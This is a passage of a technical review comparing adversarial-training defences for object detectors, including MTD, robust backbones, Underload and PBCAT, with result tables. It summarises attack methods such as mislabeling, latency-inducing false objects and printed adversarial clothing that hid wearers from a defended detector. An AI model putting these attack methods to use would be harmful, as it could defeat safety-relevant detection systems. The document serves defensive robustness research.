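|---|---|---|---|---|---|
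| backbone trained on clean ImageNet | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 | 34.6 |
| detector trained on clean VOC | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| backbone trained on attacked ImageNet | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 | 49.0 |
| backbone trained on attacked ImageNet | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 |
| backbone trained on attacked ImageNet | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| backbone trained on attacked ImageNet | AdamW | zero | 64.5 | 30.0 | 49.9 |

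With SGD at the full learning rate, replacing the clean detector's weights with the robust backbone raises the score under the classification attack from 19.0 to 29.0, which is 10.0 of the 13.2 points that the whole recipe adds. The learning rate can undo most of this gain, since the score is only 21.2 with AdamW at the full rate.

A learning rate of zero freezes the backbone, so detection training changes only the rest of the network. The detector still scores 30.0 under the classification attack and 49.9 under the box attack. Its backbone was trained to withstand only attacks on image labels, yet it also protects the box predictions. If most of a detector's robustness comes from features that both branches share, the choice between two detection losses should make little difference, as long as the attack disturbs those features.

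The robust backbone also brings much more adversarial training data, because ImageNet is far larger than the 16,551 images of PASCAL VOC. The experiment does not separate the effect of this extra data from the effect of training the backbone first. When Li, Chen and Hu instead trained ten times as long on the detection images alone, from a clean starting point, robustness levelled off well below what their recipe achieved.

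Adversarial training on ImageNet takes three or four times as long as clean training, but anyone who uses a published backbone can skip it. For the detection stage, Li, Chen and Hu used fast adversarial training, which needs about as much computation as ordinary training. They compared it with full ten-step PGD training, which needs roughly ten times as much. PGD training scored 32.4 under the classification attack and 68.9 on clean images, while fast training scored 32.2 and 69.7.

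Increasing the number of times the fast method repeats each batch traded clean accuracy for robustness, over a much wider range than switching between MTD, CWAT and the total loss. With two repeats instead of four, the clean score rose to 75.7 and the score under the classification attack fell to 25.7. With six repeats, the scores were 64.7 and 31.1.

Tests on COCO with a budget of 4 also suggest that the backbone matters. Li, Chen and Hu trained three very different detectors with the same robust ResNet-50: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS, which uses no anchors, and DN-DETR, a variant of DETR that trains faster. The detectors scored between 25.2 and 27.7 under the classification attack. Switching to ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone that is also more robust on ImageNet, raised the scores to between 31.7 and 32.4.

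The transfer of perturbations between detectors provides independent support. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit computed perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. These lowered the mAP of RetinaNet, a different detector with the same type of backbone, from 28.7 to 2.2, but lowered that of a Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0. Sharing a backbone with the attacked detector evidently made a detector more vulnerable than sharing the rest of its design.

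One possible reason is that a perturbation grows as it passes through a network's layers, so stopping it early is more effective. Li, Chen and Hu tested this on a ResNet-50 that classifies images from 100 ImageNet classes. They split the network into an early and a late half with about the same number of weights, and adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. Accuracy under attack was 38.6 per cent when they trained the early half and 9.9 per cent when they trained the late half.

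### Are trained detectors really better at resisting box attacks?

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the adversarially trained detectors in the re-evaluation score about twice as high under the box attack as under the classification attack. For example, an SSD trained on the total loss scores 37.7 under the box attack and 20.7 under the classification attack. The gap comes from training, because undefended detectors fail under both attacks. Dong and colleagues saw the same difference in an MTD-trained SSD, where attacks changed the class predictions much more than the boxes.

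Part of this advantage arises because a box can move some distance before AP50 counts it as wrong. Li, Chen and Hu also report COCO results at a stricter threshold of 0.75. All three detectors in the table use the robust ResNet-50 and were trained on total-loss attacks.

| Detector | IoU threshold | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5 | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 |
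| Faster R-CNN | 0.75 | 31.6 | 15.1 | 17.0 |
| FCOS | 0.5 | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 |
| FCOS | 0.75 | 32.4 | 15.9 | 28.0 |
| DN-DETR | 0.5 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 |
| DN-DETR | 0.75 | 33.4 | 17.1 | 25.0 |

On Faster R-CNN, the box attack removes 18 per cent of the clean score at the looser threshold and 46 per cent at the stricter one (0.75), where it does almost as much damage as the classification attack. Many boxes must therefore have moved far enough to fail the stricter threshold but not the looser one. On FCOS and DN-DETR, the box attack also removes a larger share of the score at 0.75, but their boxes are much more robust, and the classification attack remains clearly more harmful.

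The classification attack reduces detection accuracy by about the same proportion at both IoU thresholds. Li, Chen and Hu found that the errors it causes are mainly missed objects and false detections on background. Loosening the IoU threshold does not help when the detector has missed an object.

A test attack that combines the classification and box-regression losses is not always stronger than one that uses the classification loss alone. The Faster R-CNN trained on total-loss attacks with the COCO recipe scores 29.3 under the class-weighted attack, which uses both losses, but 25.5 under the classification attack.

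### What happened to MTD's advantage?

The table shows the two comparisons on SSD. Each cell gives the score for total-loss training first, then the score for MTD.

| Comparison | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38.7 / 48.0 | 18.3 / 29.1 | 27.2 / 31.9 |
| re-evaluation | 54.8 / 55.3 | 20.7 / 19.6 | 37.7 / 38.1 |

On clean images and under the box attack, the gap between the two methods closed because scores improved more with total-loss training than with MTD. Under the classification attack, it closed mainly because MTD's score fell by 9.5 points. The two changes may have different causes, and the experiments differ in at least six ways.

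| What differed | 2019 | Re-evaluation | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting weights | random | detector trained on clean images | other starting weights compared, for total-loss training only |
| steps in the test attack | full-size, according to the re-evaluation | a quarter of the budget | four sizes tried, but no comparison of MTD with total-loss training at each |
| steps in the training attack | one full-size step | fast method by default | fast and ten-step training compared, for total-loss training only |
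| detector | SSD | SSD and Faster R-CNN | little difference between methods on either |
| MTD's rule | one task for the whole image | larger loss for each object, as written | none |
| loss weights | plain sum | plain sum, as written, but two detector designs | none |

Better starting weights are a plausible reason that total-loss training improved. In 2019, it produced a detector that performed poorly even on clean images, and starting from a working detector would avoid that problem. On Faster R-CNN, replacing an ImageNet backbone with a fully trained clean detector raised the clean score of total-loss training by 13.9 points. Neither experiment compared random and trained starting weights for both methods, so this explanation remains untested.

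The smaller test steps could explain why MTD's score fell. Zhang and Wang trained MTD on single full-size steps, which may not prepare a detector for a more careful search. An intermediate result from Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. They started from trained weights but, according to Li, Chen and Hu, tested with full-size steps. MTD beat the unclipped sum by 4.8 points under the classification attack, less than half its 2019 lead. But they trained MTD with the fast method, and the two detectors may not have had the same training procedure.

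It is also possible that the re-evaluation tested a different MTD. Chen and colleagues noted in 2021 that no official code was available, so later researchers had to write their own. Li, Chen and Hu describe MTD as raising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max\{\ell_{cls,i},\, \ell_{box,i}\}$$

where $K$ is the number of objects and each $\ell$ is one object's loss. The original algorithm instead chooses one task for the whole image.

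Suppose a dog has a classification loss of 2.0 and a box-regression loss of 0.4, while a car in the same image has a classification loss of 0.3 and a box-regression loss of 0.9. Under the formula, the attack raises the dog's classification loss and the car's box-regression loss together. This mixes the gradients of the two tasks, which Zhang and Wang designed MTD to avoid. If the code follows the formula, the re-evaluation shows that this variant has no advantage over the total loss, but the original rule still needs the same test.

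The scale of the losses would also matter more under the formula. If a designer multiplied all box-regression losses by 10, the dog's would rise to 4.0 and exceed its classification loss, so the attack would switch to the boxes of both objects. If the box-regression loss had a small weight, the formula would produce almost a plain classification attack.

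## Does training on one kind of detection error protect against the others?

Training on one kind of error gives a detector partial protection against others. In 2026, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on images from mislabeling, fabrication and random-output attacks, then tested each detector against all of them. A YOLOv3 fine-tuned on clean images scored 8.3 mAP under the random-output attack. Fine-tuning on a mislabeling attack instead raised this to 49.4, and fine-tuning on the random-output attack itself raised it to 69.1. Fine-tuning on a mix of the two attacks gave good scores against both. Winter and colleagues probably did not recompute the test images for the fine-tuned detectors, so these scores may overstate the detectors' robustness.

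### The four attacks

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAA (context-aware attack), a mislabeling attack that changes the label of one object and alters the rest of the scene to match. For example, to make a detector label a bird as a table, the attacker looks up which objects often appear near tables in ordinary photographs. Chairs do, so the attacker also makes the detector label a second bird as a chair and may make it detect a chair that isn't there. The attacker computes the perturbation by applying TOG's mislabeling update to a weighted sum of several detectors' losses, and adds these supporting objects one at a time until an unknown detector makes the desired mistake.

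*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) introduced EBAD, which also combines several detectors, adjusting the weight of each to suit the detector under attack. EBAD requires access to the attacked detector's loss. Winter and colleagues used it for mislabeling.

OSFD (object-aware significant feature distortion) is a random-output attack that suppresses a detector's most important internal features and amplifies those around them, which produces false detections. Phantom Sponges is the fabrication attack.

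The attacks differ greatly in strength. The table gives averages for attacks on VOC images, with OSFD computed on YOLOv3. The Euclidean length combines the changes to all pixel values. LPIPS compares the features that a classification network extracts from the original and attacked images, and is 0 if they are identical.

| Attack and strength setting | Error sought | Largest pixel change | Euclidean length | LPIPS |
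|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, 30 | wrong labels | 56 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, 10 | wrong labels | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, 50 | wrong labels | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 |
| OSFD | any | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | false objects | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

The strength settings of EBAD and CAA are not comparable. EBAD's setting limits the total perturbation, while CAA's sets the size of each step, so CAA's total perturbation can be larger than its setting.

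OSFD's length is too large to come from its perturbation alone. VOC images are at most 500 pixels on each side, so changing every value by 7 would give a length of at most about 6,100. Part of the measured change must come from resizing, because OSFD resizes each image before attacking it, and Winter and colleagues measured the length after resizing the image back.

### Separating wrong labels from wrong boxes

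To measure damage to boxes and labels separately, Winter and colleagues added two scores to mAP. *AP_loc* is average precision with all classes merged into one. A box around a dog counts as correct even if the detector calls it a cat. The *classification success ratio* (CSR) is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\sum_c TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

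Here $TP_c$ is the number of correct detections of class $c$, and $N_{GT}$ is the number of true objects. For each object, only the most confident box with an IoU above 0.5 counts.

Suppose an image set contains ten objects and the detector normally gets all of them right. If an attack changes four labels but leaves the boxes alone, CSR falls to 60 per cent and AP_loc stays at 100. If the attack hides four objects instead, CSR again falls to 60 per cent, but AP_loc falls too. Localization failures can therefore lower CSR, although the paper describes it as independent of them. An attack that only adds false boxes elsewhere leaves CSR unchanged but can lower AP_loc.

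The two scores together show the damage more clearly. EBAD with a budget of 50 lowered the original YOLOv3's CSR from 85.8 to 41.7 but its AP_loc only from 79.6 to 64.0, as expected from a mislabeling attack. OSFD left a CSR of 25.6 and an AP_loc of 5.2. The detector still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects, so such a low AP_loc means that many wrong boxes ranked above the right ones.

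### Training on one attack at a time

Winter and colleagues started from weights trained on COCO, then fine-tuned YOLOv3 for 50 passes through the VOC 2007 training images and Faster R-CNN for 20. They computed EBAD and OSFD on the detector they were defending, CAA on both detectors together, and Phantom Sponges on YOLOv3 only. The table gives mAP for YOLOv3. The number after CAA or EBAD is the strength setting.

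| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA-30 | EBAD-10 | EBAD-50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA-30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD-10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD-50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
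| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |

Training on any of the attacks helped against the other kinds of error, but the amount varied widely. OSFD training did nearly as well as CAA training against CAA, but trailed EBAD-50 training by 12.5 points against EBAD-50. EBAD-50 training trailed OSFD training by 19.7 points against OSFD.

The strength of the training attack mattered, as well as the type of error it causes. EBAD-10 and EBAD-50 use the same method to cause the same error, yet training on the weaker EBAD-10 gave a score of only 39.3 against EBAD-50. OSFD training did much better on that test, even though OSFD isn't designed specifically to cause wrong labels. EBAD-50 training also lowered the score on clean images more, by 7.1 points compared with 0.4 for EBAD-10.

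Training on Phantom Sponges protected mainly against that same attack. Every attacked image carried the same perturbation, so the detector could learn to ignore that one pattern. Even when only a quarter of the training images carried it, the detector scored 70.1 against it. Phantom Sponges is also a weak test, because a detector fine-tuned on clean images still scores 63.9 against it.

The results for Faster R-CNN show a larger gap between kinds of attack. OSFD here means images computed on Faster R-CNN.

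| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA-30 | EBAD-50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean images | 80.4 | 8.0 | 30.2 | 3.6 | 65.1 |
| CAA-30 | 76.9 | 70.3 | 59.0 | 38.0 | 70.0 |
| EBAD-10 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 55.7 | 35.4 | 69.4 |
| EBAD-50 | 74.9 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 33.7 | 67.5 |
| OSFD | 74.5 | 65.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Phantom Sponges | 78.1 | 19.5 | 33.9 | 7.9 | 75.0 |

Under the OSFD attack, Faster R-CNN scored about 30 points lower with each of the three versions of mislabeling training than with OSFD training. Raising EBAD's budget from 10 to 50 did not help here, although it had added 12.5 points on YOLOv3.

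### Were the test images made for the trained detectors?

Winter and colleagues write that they tested the fine-tuned detectors against the same set of attacks as in their earlier benchmark. They don't state whether they computed new perturbations for each fine-tuned detector or reused fixed adversarial images, but the scores strongly suggest that they reused images.

Several detectors did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scored 73.5 on clean images, 73.6 under EBAD-10 and 73.9 under CAA with a setting of 10. The EBAD-50-trained version scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 under EBAD-10. Fixed perturbations could improve a detector's accuracy because they make the test images look more like the training images, whereas an attacker with access to the trained detector would be unlikely to improve it.

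The scores are also very high for such large perturbations. In Li, Chen and Hu's re-evaluation, a Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone fell from 69.7 to 32.2 under an attack computed against it with a budget of 8. Winter and colleagues' Faster R-CNN, trained with EBAD-50, fell only from 74.9 to 64.5 under a budget of 50. The experiments differ in other ways too, but fixed images would explain much of the contrast.

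Reusing images also saves computing time. On the graphics card that Winter and colleagues used for timing, OSFD took 44 seconds per image, CAA took 84 and EBAD took 17. Attacking the 4,952 test images with OSFD would take about 60 hours for each trained detector, and they trained more than 20 versions of YOLOv3 alone. The computing time also rules out ordinary adversarial training, because attacking 5,011 training images afresh in each of 50 passes would take over four months with OSFD. Winter and colleagues used only one attacked version of each photograph in a training set.

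If the test images were fixed, the experiments measure how well a detector resists perturbations made for an earlier version of itself. That would also explain why fine-tuning on clean images raised YOLOv3's score under EBAD-10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Fine-tuning changed the network, so the old perturbations would have fitted it less well. Winter and colleagues instead attribute the gain to fine-tuning on photographs more like the test images, since the original detector had been trained on COCO. But the clean mAP stayed at 75.8, so there is little sign that the detector had become better suited to VOC.

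The protection also held against perturbations computed on another detector. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scored 69.8 on OSFD images computed on Faster R-CNN, slightly more than on those computed on YOLOv3. These results are relevant to the realistic threat of an attacker who can only compute perturbations on other detectors, but they don't show what would happen under an adaptive attack.

### Adding clean images

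Attacking only some of the training images might recover clean accuracy. Winter and colleagues tested this by attacking a quarter, half or three quarters of them. The table gives clean mAP, then mAP under OSFD.

| Share of images attacked | YOLOv3, CAA-30 training | YOLOv3, OSFD training | Faster R-CNN, CAA-30 training | Faster R-CNN, OSFD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.2 / 23.0 | 74.1 / 64.1 | 79.6 / 12.9 | 77.8 / 58.0 |
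| 50% | 73.6 / 41.4 | 71.8 / 66.0 | 78.8 / 20.4 | 76.6 / 63.3 |
| 75% | 72.8 / 49.4 | 72.8 / 67.8 | 77.8 / 29.6 | 75.7 / 65.8 |
| 100% | 72.2 / 53.0 | 73.5 / 69.1 | 76.9 / 38.0 | 74.5 / 67.4 |

Protection against an unfamiliar attack depended much more on the share of training images that were attacked than protection against a familiar one did. Cutting that share from 100 to 25 per cent lowered YOLOv3's score under OSFD by 30 points when the model was trained on CAA, but by only 5 points when it was trained on OSFD.

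Winter and colleagues conclude that attacking every image is probably more efficient, because adding clean images to training recovers little accuracy. This describes YOLOv3 well, but on Faster R-CNN, applying OSFD perturbations to only a quarter of the images raised the clean score by 3.3 points and the score under EBAD-50 from 51.5 to 55.7. A trainer who cares about clean accuracy and expects mislabeling attacks might prefer that mixture.

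With OSFD training, YOLOv3's scores on clean images fall from 73.5 to 71.8 as the share of attacked training images drops from 100 to 50 per cent, then rise to 74.1. EBAD-10 training shows a similar dip. Training on more clean images should not normally make a detector worse on clean images, so differences of about two points may be due to chance.

### Mixing OSFD and EBAD

Winter and colleagues then divided the training images between two attacks, so that each image was altered by only one of them. The best combinations for YOLOv3 paired OSFD with EBAD-50.

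| Share of OSFD / EBAD-50 | Clean | CAA-30 | EBAD-50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges | Lowest score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| 75 / 25 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| 50 / 50 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 65.2 |
| 25 / 75 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 65.5 |
| 0 / 100 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 | 49.4 |

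When trained on 75 per cent OSFD and 25 per cent EBAD-50, the detector scored 11.3 points higher under EBAD-50 than when trained on OSFD alone. It scored only 0.2 points lower under OSFD and 0.5 lower on clean images. The lowest score under attack varied by no more than a point across the three mixtures, but clean accuracy was higher with more OSFD.

The same 75/25 mixture worked on Faster R-CNN. The detector trained on it scored 74.3 on clean images, 62.1 under EBAD-50 and 65.8 under OSFD, so it was within 2.4 points of the better single-attack detector under each attack.

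The separate scores for boxes and labels show what each part contributes on YOLOv3. Each cell gives AP_loc, then CSR.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD-50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean images | 80.0 / 83.8 | 62.9 / 46.2 | 5.2 / 22.3 |
| EBAD-50 | 74.5 / 79.9 | 72.8 / 73.9 | 57.5 / 66.4 |
| OSFD | 77.7 / 82.2 | 66.6 / 62.7 | 73.8 / 78.1 |
| half of each | 76.7 / 81.5 | 72.5 / 73.7 | 72.6 / 77.3 |

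The table uses the equal mixture because the paper's AP_loc and CSR rows for the 75/25 and 25/75 mixtures appear to be swapped. The row labelled as mostly OSFD scores lower than the other under OSFD and higher under EBAD-50, while two separate mAP tables in the paper show the opposite.

Training on EBAD-50, an attack that causes wrong labels, also protected the boxes substantially. Under the OSFD attack, it raised AP_loc from 5.2 to 57.5, about three quarters of the improvement from training on OSFD itself. Training on OSFD also restored many labels under EBAD-50, raising CSR from 46.2 to 62.7.

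### Do complementary errors explain the gain?

Winter and colleagues argue that the mixture works because its attacks have different outcomes, which force the detector to learn features robust to both spatial and semantic perturbations. A simpler explanation is that the mixture contains both attacks used in the tests where the gain was largest.

The partly clean training sets help to separate these explanations. When a quarter of the training images had OSFD perturbations and the rest were clean, YOLOv3 scored 64.1 under OSFD. Replacing the clean images with EBAD-50 images raised the score to 65.5. For Faster R-CNN, the same change raised it from 58.0 to 60.6. Nearly all of the protection against OSFD therefore came from the OSFD images. The reverse comparison, with EBAD-50 and clean images, is missing.

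A gain against attacks absent from the training set would be a stronger sign that the two training attacks complement each other. On YOLOv3, the 75/25 mixture scored 2.8 points more than the better single-attack detector under CAA-30, and 2.0 points more under Phantom Sponges. On Faster R-CNN, the gains were only 0.2 and 0.6 points. With one training run per setting, gains of this size could be due to chance.

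A YOLOv3 trained on 75 per cent OSFD and 25 per cent CAA-30 scored 58.4 under EBAD-50, compared with 64.8 for one trained on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD-50. CAA and EBAD both change labels, so the two mixtures should have worked about equally well if the kind of error were decisive. The gap could be because the EBAD mixture included the test attack itself, or because EBAD-50 changes the image much more than CAA-30 does.

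The results for Faster R-CNN give the complementary-error explanation some support, because training on mislabeling left a weakness that matches the kind of error it did not include. Under OSFD, the detector trained on EBAD-50 had a CSR of 64.8 but an AP_loc of only 41.0. It still found and correctly labelled almost two thirds of the objects, but it gave high confidence to many wrong boxes. Training on OSFD raised AP_loc to 74.6.

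Even so, OSFD and EBAD differ in more than the errors they cause. OSFD distorts internal features with changes of at most 7 before resizing, while EBAD-50 uses the losses of several detectors and makes changes of up to 50. Random output can also include wrong labels, so the two aims overlap.

The TOG attacks of Chow and colleagues would allow a cleaner comparison, because vanishing, fabrication and mislabeling can use the same update rule and perturbation budget. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a separate detector on each of them. Winter and colleagues left TOG out because its perturbations transfer poorly, and they included no vanishing attack because they found no recent one with available code. Their experiments therefore don't show whether training on other errors would protect against an attack designed only to hide objects.

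### Targeted attacks on an MTD-trained SSD

Lébé and colleagues published LipSSD experiments in July 2026 that provide some evidence on hidden objects. They trained an SSD with MTD, which uses classification and box attacks, then tested it against DAG and three TOG attacks that it had not trained on. These were white-box attacks with 40 to 100 steps, so they are a more demanding test than fixed images.

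The budget, a limit on the Euclidean length of the change to the image, was 1 in training and 5 in testing, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a 300 by 300 pixel colour image, a length of 5 is equivalent to changing every value by about 2.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| SSD version | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
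| ordinary | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Lipschitz-constrained | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| Lipschitz-constrained, MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

MTD training raised the scores under all three TOG attacks from below 1 to between 32.6 and 38.4. Training on attacks that only raise a loss can therefore protect against attacks that hide, invent or relabel objects. Lébé and colleagues did not train a detector on either loss alone, so their results don't show which loss provides this protection.

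The MTD detector scored higher under the TOG attacks than under the classification attack it had trained on. This is probably due more to the attacks than to the training, because the constrained detector without adversarial training shows the same pattern. An attack designed to produce a specific wrong output isn't necessarily the most efficient way to lower mAP.

A *Lipschitz constraint* limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. Lébé and colleagues build it into the layers of the backbone and the classification branch, but leave the box-regression branch unconstrained. The version in the table relaxes the limit somewhat to preserve accuracy. The constraint doesn't involve any attack, so it can't protect better against one kind of error just because the detector saw that kind in training.

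Adding the constraint to MTD lowered its scores under the two attacks used in training, by 3.6 points for the classification attack and 1.4 for the box attack. It raised the scores under the other four attacks, by 1.6 points for vanishing, 3.6 for fabrication, 5.2 for DAG and 15.3 for mislabeling. This suggests that part of MTD's protection is specific to the attacks it was trained on. The constrained classification branch may explain the large gain under mislabeling. But SSD also uses its class scores to decide whether an object is present, so this explanation doesn't easily account for the small gain under vanishing.

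### Training against floods of false objects

Phantom Sponges is a *latency attack* because its false boxes slow the detector down. *Overload* (2023) presents another, which maximises the confidence of individual objects without using information about their locations. It describes the method as a variant of attacks that make objects appear, meant to produce more objects than the detector can process in time. It suggests adversarial training as one defence.

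*Can't Slow me Down* develops that defence, called Underload. The trainer attacks the objectness loss and masks out the perturbation over the true objects, so the perturbation mainly affects the background. Latency attacks tend to create false objects there first, because background needs less perturbation than an area that already contains an object.

The training proceeds as follows.

1. Start from a trained detector, with a mask as large as each object.
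2. Compute an objectness attack of up to four steps with a budget of 1, and remove the part under the masks.
3. Update the detector to lower its total loss on the attacked images.
4. After a set number of passes, shrink the masks and continue, until the number of boxes under attack is low enough for the hardware to process in time.

Shrinking a mask exposes more of the object to the perturbation. In tests on VOC, larger masks steadily improved clean accuracy, while robustness peaked when masks were about 0.9 times the object's size.

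The next table compares this method with MTD and with training on unmasked objectness attacks, following Choi and Tian. It gives AP50 on VOC under three latency attacks.

| Detector | Training | Clean | Daedalus | Phantom Sponges | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | ordinary | 73.3 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| YOLOv5s | MTD | 57.7 | 50.1 | 54.7 | 49.4 |
| YOLOv5s | objectness | 55.9 | 48.4 | 53.3 | 49.2 |
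| YOLOv5s | Underload | 68.9 | 50.3 | 61.3 | 53.3 |
| YOLOv8s | ordinary | 82.5 | 18.8 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| YOLOv8s | MTD | 68.8 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 53.0 |
| YOLOv8s | objectness | 68.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 62.4 |
| YOLOv8s | Underload | 72.6 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 66.5 |

MTD protected YOLOv5s at least as well as objectness training did, although it attacks only the classification and box-regression losses. This is surprising because the objectness attack resembles a latency attack much more closely than MTD's attacks do. In *Can't Slow me Down*, the detector's outputs under the latency attack Overload had a cosine similarity of 0.875 to 0.95 with its outputs under an objectness attack, but only 0 to 0.2 with those under a classification attack. An attack can evidently be useful in training even if it affects the output very differently from the test attack. One reason is probably that MTD still trains the detector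 to lower its total loss, including the objectness loss, on every attacked image.

The result is less favourable to MTD on YOLOv8s, where MTD scored 9.4 points lower than objectness training under the Overload attack. On this model, the objectness attack has to act on the class scores.

Underload scored highest in every column among the adversarially trained detectors, but on YOLOv5s much of its lead came from better clean accuracy. It was 11.2 points ahead of MTD on clean images but only 0.2 points ahead under Daedalus, where it kept 73 per cent of its clean score and MTD kept 87 per cent. On YOLOv8s, the two kept about the same share of their clean scores under Daedalus, and Underload kept a much larger share under Overload.

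The defence also restored speed. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and other edge devices, an ONNX version of YOLOv5s took 30.3 milliseconds per clean image and 100.8 under Overload. After Underload training, it took 29.8 milliseconds under the attack. DETR and its faster relative RT-DETR need this defence less, because they don't use non-maximum suppression and their processing time barely changed with the number of objects.

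Underload tests robustness only against latency attacks, all of which are designed to raise the confidence of false boxes. It doesn't test attacks that hide or relabel objects, so its results don't show whether training against false objects protects against other errors. Winter and colleagues tested this with Phantom Sponges and found limited protection against OSFD and EBAD-50, but they trained on a single fixed pattern. Underload computes its perturbations during training, which might give broader protection.

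## Does training on full-image perturbations protect against patches, and the reverse?

The training attacks described so far change pixels all over the image, usually by small amounts, whereas a patch attack makes large changes in a small area. Training on full-image perturbations often gives partial protection against patches, but it fails against some patterns made to attack the trained detector. Combining the two in training works better. Almost no one has tested whether training on patches protects against faint full-image perturbations.

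### How a patch attack differs

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, write the attacked image as

$$x' = M \odot A(P) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

where $P$ is the patch, $A$ scales and positions it, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The formula has no perturbation budget. An attacker who wants to print the patch usually optimises it under random changes of size, position and lighting, and restricts it to printable colours.

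Patch attacks usually use a loss designed to hide an object. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvPatch, an early attack on person detectors that minimises the highest detection score in each image, which makes it a vanishing attack. But *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes DPatch, which attacks classification and box regression together. Anyone using patches in adversarial training therefore has to choose a shape as well as a loss.

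AdvPatch makes each patch a square with sides 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box. For a box of 100 by 300 pixels, the side is 63 pixels and the patch covers 13 per cent of the box. If the patch changes the pixel values it covers by a root mean square of 100, the Euclidean length of the change is about 10,900. Changing every value in a 416 by 416 pixel image by 4 gives a length of only about 2,900.

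Texture attacks cover even more of the object by printing a pattern over a whole set of clothes. AdvTexture repeats one tile across the fabric, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage.

### Clothes made for the trained detector

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN that Li, Chen and Hu had adversarially trained on full-image perturbations with a budget of 4. They optimised clothing textures on a rendered 3D person and measured AP50 for the person class. A texture made for the undefended detector reduced that detector's AP50 to 0.03, but the adversarially trained detector still scored 62.65 against it. The adversarially trained detector's score fell to 5.97 when they made a texture for it. An adversarially trained FCOS scored 5.24 against a texture made for it.

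They then printed the textures, had them made into shirts and trousers, and filmed two people turning in circles. An attack counted as successful in a frame if the detector found no person with both confidence and IoU above 0.5. Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector hid the wearer from the adversarially trained detector in 5.47 per cent of frames, while clothes designed to fool the adversarially trained detector hid the wearer from it in 76.56 per cent. Full-image training therefore largely stopped a pattern designed for another detector, but gave little protection against an attacker with access to the trained one.

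Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, keep the full-image-trained detector and add a step before it that finds areas with unusually strong contrast at several scales and blurs them. The detector then has to withstand only the fainter patterns that remain. They report an AP50 more than 21 points above that of earlier defences under adaptive attacks.

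### PBCAT: patches and faint noise together

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, instead change the training attack. PBCAT stands for "patch-based composite adversarial training". It adds strong perturbations in small areas of each object and a faint perturbation over the whole image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta_p,\, \delta_g} L(\theta,\; x + M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g,\; y) \Big], \qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty \le 64, \quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty \le 4$$

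$L$ is the detector's total loss, $\delta_p$ is the patch perturbation and $\delta_g$ is the full-image perturbation. The patches can change pixel values by at most 64, so they are much fainter than the patches an attacker can print.

The trainer builds the mask $M$ as follows.

1. Give each object a 50 per cent chance of receiving a patch, so that the detector also sees objects without one.
2. Choose the patch's centre at random, with positions near the middle of the object's box more likely. A fixed position would let the detector work out the box from the patch.
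3. Draw a square with sides 0.28 times the box's diagonal and divide it into 64 smaller squares.
4. Compute the average size of the loss gradient in each small square, and keep the 32 with the largest values.

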